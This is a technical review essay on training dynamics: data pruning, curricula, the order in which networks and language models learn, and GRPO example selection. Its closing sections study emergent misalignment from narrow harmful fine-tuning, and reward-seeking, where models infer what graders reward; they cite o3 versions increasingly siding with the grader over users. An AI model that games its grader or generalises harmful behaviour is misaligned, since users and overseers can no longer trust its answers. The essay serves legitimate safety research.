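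On ImageNet the gains were much smaller. Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores, and most did better than random pruning. But only a few matched the accuracy of the full dataset with noticeably fewer pictures, and they still needed about 80 per cent of them. Pruning with any of the scores also made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until the experimenters corrected for it. The gains may have been small partly because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative pictures.

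*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score is generally unsuitable when keeping 30 per cent of a dataset or less. Paul and colleagues also saw accuracy drop sharply at extreme levels of pruning. They suspect that the remaining examples no longer cover every kind of example in the test data.

Fine-tuning seems to be an exception. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, on 10 per cent of CIFAR-10. It did at least as well as when they fine-tuned it on the whole set. This fits the geometric account, because a pretrained network may already have a rough boundary. Having that boundary may also explain why RoBERTa-large did well when fine-tuned on the ambiguous third of a data map.

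### Imposing an order

Wu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of curricula on images. They ranked the images by consistency score and compared three orders: easy first, hard first and random. In each case, they started training on part of the dataset and added the rest on a schedule. They tried 180 schedules for each order, with three seeds each, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Many of these schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with 180 attempts some will do so by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as the standard. No order beat that standard significantly. The random order did as well as the others, and on CIFAR-10 it gave the best average.

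Easy-first training did help when training time was short. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy in runs of 1,760 steps and helped even more in runs of 352 steps (about one epoch). In the shortest runs, the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from seeing a smaller set of pictures more often.

Easy-first training also helped when labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels, and easy-first training did best by a large margin at every noise level. But with 20 and 60 per cent noise, the best schedules never showed the network the mislabelled pictures, so the improvement came from leaving those pictures out rather than from the order. Results on photographs of food were similar, with no gain in standard training but a clear one when training was short or labels were noisy.

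One reason that showing networks easy examples first doesn't help is that they already tend to learn in that order, so imposing it changes very little. Wu and colleagues tried a schedule that showed only a fifth of the pictures for the first 80 per cent of training. When the easy pictures came first, the network learned the dataset in much the same order as it would have anyway. Only the hard-first schedule changed the order substantially.

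Ordinary training also shifts toward hard examples without any schedule, because easy examples lose most of their influence once the network has learned them. If Chatterjee's account is right, the gradients of hard examples partly cancel early on, so including them from the start does little harm. Leaving them out mainly gives the network less time to learn them. This matters less in a very short run, which would end before the network learned them anyway. With noisy labels, it is better if the network never learns many of the examples it would otherwise learn late.

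Hacohen and colleagues also tried using the order in which their networks had learned the examples as a curriculum. They report that it "did not seem to benefit the learning", but give no figures.

Some theoretical work supports a limited benefit. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) studies a model in which a small useful signal is hidden among many irrelevant variations. When each example appears only once, easy-first training speeds up learning but has little effect on final accuracy. In a sizeable range of settings, easy-first and hard-first training both help, which may explain why earlier researchers recommended opposite orders.

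### Problems a language model can sometimes solve

The case for hard examples looks stronger in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) tested this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

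Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the original model solved a problem in several attempts. They then compared four ways of choosing a tenth of the problems for training, using the same number of training steps for each. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
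|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the largest gain every time, but training on a random tenth of the problems came within five points of that gain, and within about one point for two of the models. The case for avoiding the easiest problems is clearer than the case for choosing the hardest.

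A simple formula helps explain this. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight attempts has mixed results is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 34 per cent at p = 0.05 or 0.95, 8 per cent at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0. A very hard problem is therefore as uninformative at first as a very easy one. But training moves the hard problem towards p = 0.5, where it provides more signal, and the easy one further towards p = 1, where it provides less. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, groups had mixed results in 34 per cent of training steps on the hardest problems but only 4 per cent on the easiest.

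Training on the hardest problems helps only if the model can sometimes solve them. Pikus and colleagues judged difficulty from only five attempts at each GSM8K problem, and a model that solves a problem a fifth of the time will fail all five attempts in about a third of cases. Their hardest tenth therefore probably included many problems the model could sometimes solve. On a dataset that is mostly too hard for the model, choosing the hardest tenth could leave it with almost nothing to learn from. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who update the selection of problems during training and favour those of moderate difficulty. This method reached a given level of performance 25 to 65 per cent faster than ordinary GRPO.

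The other results of Pikus and colleagues are less certain. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, a tenth of the training set was only 12 problems. They also report that only the model trained on hard problems improved on a much harder mathematics competition, but it solved only one more of the 15 questions than before.

The practical advice also has a weakness. It is meant for people who can afford to annotate only a few problems, but measuring the model's success rate requires a correct answer for every problem in the pool, so they would have to do most of the annotation first. The method saves training time when the answers already exist.

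### Removing hard examples and generating new ones

Research on software security points the other way. Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025), in *Smart Cuts*, trained CodeBERT, a language model for program code, to recognise functions with security flaws. They drew data maps and removed the hard-to-learn functions, which they defined by a confidence below 0.3 and a variability below 0.4. Removing 207 functions, roughly 2 per cent of the training set, raised the F1 score from 0.485 to 0.588. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.)

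But removing 207 functions at random also raised the score, to 0.536. Removing a random 2 per cent of the data should make almost no difference, so about half the improvement may be due to variation between runs. The experimenters had also chosen the best result from maps drawn at eight epochs, which makes a result that was high by chance more likely to be chosen.

In a training set with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, 79 per cent of the hard-to-learn ones were labelled "sound". People usually label code "sound" when nobody has reported a flaw in it, so some of these functions may still contain undiscovered flaws. Lan and colleagues suggest this explanation but leave checking the labels to future work.

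In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) generated hard examples during training. They trained an image classifier entirely on pictures from a text-to-image model. Whenever the classifier stopped improving, they steered the image model towards pictures for which the classifier spread its probabilities over many classes, and added these to the training set. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, 400,000 pictures made this way were as useful as 3 million ordinary synthetic ones. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 of them did better than 13 million ordinary ones.

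Too much steering lowered accuracy, probably because it produced harmful outliers. Even the best classifier reached only 55.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.6 per cent for one trained on real photographs.

What counted as hard also changed during training. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated pictures of school buses, the early hard ones often had unusual colours, while later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. They also found that the classifier had made fewer errors earlier in training on pictures it got wrong when they were added to the training data. Part of this result is automatic, because they selected the pictures for being wrong at that moment, so the error rate could only be lower at other times. The change in the school bus pictures is better evidence that a fixed difficulty ranking can go out of date.

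### Why the results conflict

Label noise explains part of the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training pictures have wrong labels, and all of them rank among the hardest 5,000. Wrong labels then make up 2 per cent of the full dataset, 4 per cent of the hardest half and 20 per cent of the hardest tenth. Keeping only hard examples therefore becomes riskier the more one prunes. The answers in GSM8K are mostly reliable, and the image model in the synthetic experiments generates pictures from class names. Labels for software flaws are much less reliable, so removing the hard examples makes sense there.

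The amount of data also matters, but how much is enough depends on what the model already knows. A network that starts from random weights needs easy examples to find a rough boundary. Pretrained language models have already learned a great deal, which may be why 747 hard mathematics problems were enough for a large gain. A network without that background would presumably learn nothing from them.

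The remaining factor is whether the model can make progress on an example. GRPO gets no signal from a problem the model never solves. In supervised training, however, the label always provides a gradient, so a network can memorise an example it has no general way of solving. Memorising helps if the example is rare but correct and similar examples appear in the test data, but it does harm if the label is wrong.

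### When pruning saves computation

If scoring costs S, a full training run costs C and pruning keeps a fraction f of the data, the total cost over R runs falls only if

R × (1 − f) × C > S

If computing the difficulty scores takes one full training run and pruning removes 30 per cent of the data, there is a net saving in training time from the fourth run onward. For ImageNet, where even good scores allow only 20 per cent to be removed, the saving starts with the sixth. Both figures assume that training time shrinks in proportion to the dataset.

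Scoring examples early in training can still take a lot of compute. Ten networks trained for 20 epochs each take 200 epochs in total, as many as one full run in Kirsch's replication. If the scores are then used to remove half of CIFAR-10, each run on the smaller dataset takes half as much compute, so there is a net saving only from the third run onward.

A smaller network can score the data for a larger one. Toneva and colleagues used a ResNet-18, which trains in two hours, to choose data for a network that takes eight. The larger network still performed almost as well as possible when trained without 30 per cent of the pictures. Scoring and training together would take about 7.6 hours, so the first run saves less than half an hour, and each later run that reuses the scores saves 2.4 hours. The ranking was already fairly good after 25 of the 200 epochs, and stopping the smaller network there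 would cut the scoring time to 15 minutes.

In practice, pruning may save less training time. Sorscher and colleagues often got better accuracy by training on the pruned dataset for as many steps as on the full one, which takes just as long. Most of this benefit appeared with fewer steps, however. They suggest pruning very large datasets once and using the result to train many models. A curriculum needs similar scores but keeps every example, so it can make up for the time spent scoring only if the network learns faster.

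## Do language models learn in a consistent order too?

The image networks in the earlier experiments were trained on each example many times. A language model goes through most of its text about once during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Without repeated examples, researchers can't count forgetting events or draw a data map. Instead, they save the model's weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and give every checkpoint the same test. They may track single words in context, rules of grammar, or skills such as turning a singular noun into its plural.

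One advantage of this approach over data maps is that memorisation can't explain a rising score if the test items never appeared in the training text. But the spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date when a model learns something, and few developers publish checkpoints. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 13 billion weights, which are far less capable than the best current ones.

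### Single words, then pairs, then longer contexts

An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it has followed the previous n − 1 words. With n = 1, it ignores the context and gives every word a probability equal to its overall frequency, so its best guess after "a cup of" might be "the". With n = 3, it uses the previous two words, "cup of", and "tea" becomes much more likely.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared language models with these counts throughout pretraining. They trained 18 small models, six seeds for each of three designs: a transformer (the standard design), Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They also used published transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they recorded the log probability the model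 gave to each of 77,999 words in sentences absent from the training data, then correlated these log probabilities with the n-gram values for n from 1 to 5.

In all the models, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the correlation with word pairs, then with longer sequences. The correlations with short sequences fell after their peaks, so the models were moving away from those predictions as well as learning new ones. From step 80 on, the 18 small models' probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or more at each step, even across architectures.

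That figure needs some caution because the models will agree with one another simply by all predicting something close to the word frequencies, much as image networks agree on trivial pictures. The small models also trained for only 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, so they provide little evidence about later learning.

The first phase is what we would expect from the optimal constant solution, because word frequencies give the lowest cross-entropy of any prediction that stays the same everywhere. The later phases resemble the distributional simplicity bias in image networks. Belrose and colleagues found a matching pattern in Pythia, a family of open transformers. The models' predictions first approached those of one-word and two-word models, then moved away from them.

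Early prediction patterns don't disappear completely. Michaelov and colleagues fitted each checkpoint's log-probabilities with three quantities: word frequency, the five-word count, and how similar the word's meaning was to its context. At the peak of the frequency phase, these explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and later in training they still explained at least half, even in the largest models. Larger models moved further from simple frequency, but even they still overrated common words relative to the five-word counts. Chang and Bergen (2025) traced some of this to circuits that predict the next word from the current one, which persist throughout transformer training but become less effective and less distinct.

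Frequency could explain why language models learn short patterns before long ones, even if the models have no preference for simplicity. A five-word sequence can never occur more often than the four-word sequence inside it, so a learner that needed to see any pattern a hundred times would still learn the short ones first. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the average possible pair occurs less than once in two billion words of text. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the main cause, because the phases appear in three different architectures. But all three are neural networks, so the comparison can't show that a different kind of learner would go through the same phases.

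### Grammar and simple skills

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall extended their work on images to grammar in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2022), written with Omri Abend. They found that language models with different starting weights, architectures and training data learned grammatical phenomena in a similar order, even though some ended up much better than others. *Position* also cites Saphra and Lopez, who found that internal representations of syntax develop before those of meaning.

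Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, made the broadest comparison, testing 91 tasks on models from four open families: three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3, LLM360's Amber and Crystal, and several sizes of Pythia. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composites, most of which chain simple operations, such as translating "hello" into French and writing the answer in capital letters. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion training tokens, and dated each task by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a threshold.

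The models first learned copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. They learned harder reasoning and many composite tasks last. With a threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Amber and Crystal correlated at 0.87, although Amber's training data were mostly natural language and Crystal's included a lot of code.

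The result depends heavily on what counts as learning a task. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare four definitions on 36 pairs of models:

| A model has learned a task when its accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 80 per cent at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Half of its own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80 per cent of its own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

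They argue that the fixed thresholds are more meaningful. A weak model whose accuracy peaks at 10 per cent reaches half of its best at 5 per cent, when it can't really do the task.

This is a good reason to distrust the lower correlations, but the higher ones are also suspect because the experimenters gave every task that a model never learned the same learning date, set after the end of training. Failing the same tasks therefore makes two models' learning orders look more similar. If a third of the tasks were too hard for both models and the models learned the rest in unrelated orders, the rank correlation would still be about 0.69. The "impossible" pictures in ImageNet inflate agreement between image networks in the same way.

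The correlations between models seem to depend partly on which tasks both models fail to learn. The smallest OLMo-2, with one billion weights, correlated at 0.92 with a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model but at only 0.72 with the 13-billion-weight model from its own family. Models of similar ability probably fail similar tasks. A cleaner test would compare only the tasks that both models eventually learn.

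Some of the dates are also noisy because the tests are short. Each of three logic tasks has 12 questions, and one reading task has five. A model that guesses on 12 true-or-false questions has a 39 per cent chance of scoring above 50 per cent at any given checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity reveals which tasks it learns at similar times. For each task, they averaged the model's activations over prompts it answered correctly to get a "function vector". They then predicted the accuracy curve of a composite task from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to its own. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

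A high correlation here doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, because correlation ignores errors in the height of the curve. For the smallest Pythia model, the correlation was 0.68, but the predicted accuracy was off by 20 percentage points on average. The method also needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can't forecast a skill before the model has any of it.

### Reversals and sudden gains

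If composite tasks depend on their parts, a model should learn them no earlier than those parts. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19, the composite came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. If the order of a composite and its two components were random, the composite would come last in only about 25 of the 76 comparisons and first in about 25. So the tendency is real, but a composite that a model never learns also counts as support for it, and models usually scored near zero throughout training on composites that required spelling a word backwards.

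In all three cases where a model learned the composite task before either of its parts, the task involved finding a first letter. The design of the tests may explain this. The simple first-letter task could ask for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites used single words or short names, so the simple task may have been harder than the version of it that the composites needed. Some words also begin with the same letter in both languages, so a model could sometimes give the first letter of a translation without translating.

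Other skills appear suddenly. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Olsson and colleagues, whom *Position* cites, found that induction heads form abruptly and early in training. According to work that Michaelov and colleagues review, these heads develop only after the model has learned the n-grams of its training data, so even a skill that appears suddenly can have a consistent place in the order of learning.

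The average loss may not reveal such gains. If a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.003. If the model learns many such skills at different times, the average loss curve can look smooth. *Position* cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found such sudden gains by separating the loss by type of example. This supports the earlier suggestion that a smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small drops, though it doesn't show that those drops come from saddles.

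Chance matters more for skills that a model can only just learn. *Position* also reports that near the threshold where a skill becomes learnable, runs with different seeds can fall into distinct groups that generalise differently. The average order across 91 tasks can be stable even when runs differ greatly on a few of them.

### Data maps in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset for several epochs, so researchers can again follow single examples. Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025), in *SOI Matters*, used this to study what happens when a model trains on two tasks, two sources of data or two languages at once. They fine-tuned BERT, or a multilingual model called XLM-R, for ten epochs and sorted the training examples into six groups:

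- always correct
- first correct by epoch 5, and correct from then on
- first correct after epoch 5, and correct from then on
- forgotten once and relearned
- forgotten at least twice, with some relearning
- not learned, with no recovery after any early success

These groups separate examples that the model learns late and keeps from those it repeatedly forgets, which a data map does not do. On the map for Persian, the examples the model always got right lay mostly in the easy-to-learn region, and those it never learned lay mostly in the hard-to-learn region. The forgotten examples appeared in all three regions, most often in the ambiguous one.

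The paper defines confidence as the average of the model's highest probability, whichever class that belongs to. If the model always gave a wrong class a probability of 0.95, the example would have a confidence of 0.95 by this definition, but at most 0.05 on an ordinary data map. Yet the unlearned Persian examples had low confidence. Perhaps the model was unsure about them, which is plausible with many classes, or perhaps the plot uses the ordinary definition.

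Training on two tasks or datasets at once hardly changed accuracy on data from the same sources as the training data. The main exception was entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where accuracy rose by 2.6 per cent when the model also learned to classify sentiment. On data from other sources, combining sources of sentiment data helped consistently, by up to 7 per cent, while combining tasks gave mixed results. Vassef and colleagues also count how many examples change groups when a second task, source or language is added. Some change is expected, because how early a network learns an example depends on the rest of its training data. But some examples would also change groups if only the random seed changed, so only changes beyond that number are evidence that the addition had an effect.

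Choosing which examples to keep, the other half of the data-map method, failed on medical exam questions. In *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics*, Wenderoth (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 182,822 questions with four answer choices each. Wenderoth calls the dataset MedQA and traces it to US licensing exams, but also describes the questions as coming from Indian medical entrance exams, which fits another dataset, MedMCQA. The out-of-distribution test was 59 questions from a British exam for general practitioners.

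| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the original exam (%) | British questions correct, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 15 |
| All | 36.1 | 18 |
| Random third | 33.4 | 12 |
| Most ambiguous third | 33.0 | 13 |

The ambiguous third was no better than a random third on either test, although it was better on WinoGrande. The result on the original exam is more informative because that test has 6,150 questions. The British test has only 59, and with one seed, that is too few to distinguish any of these models from guessing.

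A likely reason is that the model learned very little medicine. By the twentieth epoch it answered 87.7 per cent of the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on validation questions never exceeded 35.7 per cent, so the map mostly recorded memorisation. After five epochs, before the model had memorised much, the points on the map were too crowded to separate. Du and colleagues had found that using maps from weak models leads to poor selections of training data. Here the same weak model was used to draw the map and then trained on the selection, so the experiment doesn't rule out using data maps for medical questions when the model drawing them can answer the questions.

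Wenderoth also checked the 100 hardest questions by hand and found no wrong labels. If 3 per cent or more of the hardest questions had wrong labels, a sample of 100 would very likely contain at least one. Official exam questions probably have few errors. Most of the other questions were also difficult for the model, and low confidence can reveal wrong labels only if the model has learned enough to contradict them.

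### Broadly bad or narrowly bad

A related question is which behaviour a model learns when several would fit its training data equally well. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one field, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is surprising because giving bad advice only about medicine would fit the same data.

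Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two and found that the broad behaviour is the more efficient and stable solution. It is more efficient because it fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable because disturbing the weights worsens the fit less. Both properties can be measured without tracking the order in which training reaches the solutions.

This resembles the pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, where either object was enough to predict the label. All the fine-tuning questions are medical, so limiting the bad advice to medicine doesn't reduce the training loss. This limit does increase the description length, from "give bad advice" to "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

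This comparison assumes that the model already has a general representation of bad advice that a small change can activate. A network with random weights has no such representation, so the broad behaviour might be no easier for it to learn than the narrow one. How simple a behaviour is to learn in fine-tuning therefore depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Which habits does reward favour?

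In reinforcement learning, a habit can become more common because it helps to earn reward, or merely because it tends to occur in answers that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the weight training gives that answer. A bar marks an average. The first term, selection, is the change from making some answers more common. The second, transmission, is the change in the trait within the answers themselves.

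Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "Certainly", and 60 per cent of those are right, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If training gives right answers twice the weight of wrong ones, the average weight is 1.6 for answers that begin with "Certainly" and 1.4 for the others. The share of answers that begin with "Certainly" then rises from 50 to 53.3 per cent, even though the word doesn't make an answer right.

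*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a test that tracked three features of a model's internal activity over 20 steps of training on GSM8K problems. One feature was initially more common in correct answers, one was more common in wrong answers, and one was unrelated to correctness. The experimenters held each answer's feature score fixed, so only selection could change the average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not the size. The features also levelled off while the model's accuracy was still improving. The test covered only three features, and a correlation at the start of training may not last.

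Selection can also favour a general method over a more accurate special one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how a model's solution strategies compete when an automatic check supplies the reward. They resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a strategy with share p and average reward f changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(f − f̄)

where f̄ is the average reward over all strategies. One consequence is that training can discourage a strategy that is correct but less general.

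Suppose a special trick always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others, while a general method solves 60 per cent of every kind. If the model uses each half the time without checking which problem it has, the trick earns an average reward of 0.2, less than the overall average of 0.4, so the model comes to use it less often. With the general method alone, the model reaches 60 per cent accuracy, but it could have reached 68 per cent by using the trick where it works and the general method everywhere else.

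### Varied training and reward-seeking

Safety researchers care about these dynamics because models may learn reward-seeking, a very general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An environment is a kind of task together with its way of scoring answers.

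*Physics of RL*, an essay using a separate toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more environments it needs before it dominates. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A short calculation shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each training step uses one of N environments, chosen at random. Each environment has its own local trick, which the model initially tries with probability 0.05. A single general strategy works in all of them, but the model initially tries it with probability 0.001. Under the simplest learning rule, a rare strategy's probability grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, like the units in the simplified attention networks of Zhang, Saxe and Latham. The training needed before a strategy's probability rises sharply is then proportional to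 1/p, where p is its starting probability. The general strategy needs 1,000 units of training. Each local trick needs 20, but is trained on only one step in N, so it takes 20N. The general strategy therefore rises first if there are more than 50 environments, or more than 500 if it starts ten times rarer.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a small replication attempt with the open model Olmo 3, in which the effect did not appear.

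One failed replication on another model doesn't refute the original result. Olmo 3 may have had less training of this kind, or less varied training, in which case the toy model would also predict a weaker effect. But that explanation is too easy to come up with after the fact. A proper test of the prediction would involve training copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total amount of training, and measuring reward-seeking in each.

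### General is not always simple

A strategy is general if it works in many situations. General strategies and simple ones don't always coincide, and whether a strategy is simple depends on the measure. Predicting words by their frequency is general because it applies everywhere, and simple because it ignores the context. Giving bad advice broadly is also general, and it is simple in one measurable sense, because it requires a smaller change to the weights.

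Unlike a local trick, reward-seeking could work in every environment, but it may take more reasoning because the model has to infer what each grader rewards. In the calculation above, reward-seeking wins because every training step can strengthen it, and its complexity matters only by making the model less likely to try it at first. This is closer to a preference for frequent patterns than for simple ones. Harmless skills such as arithmetic have the same advantage because they are also useful in many environments.

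A strategy can also be simple without being general. The negation shortcut in MultiNLI takes only a few words to state, but it depends on how people wrote that dataset.
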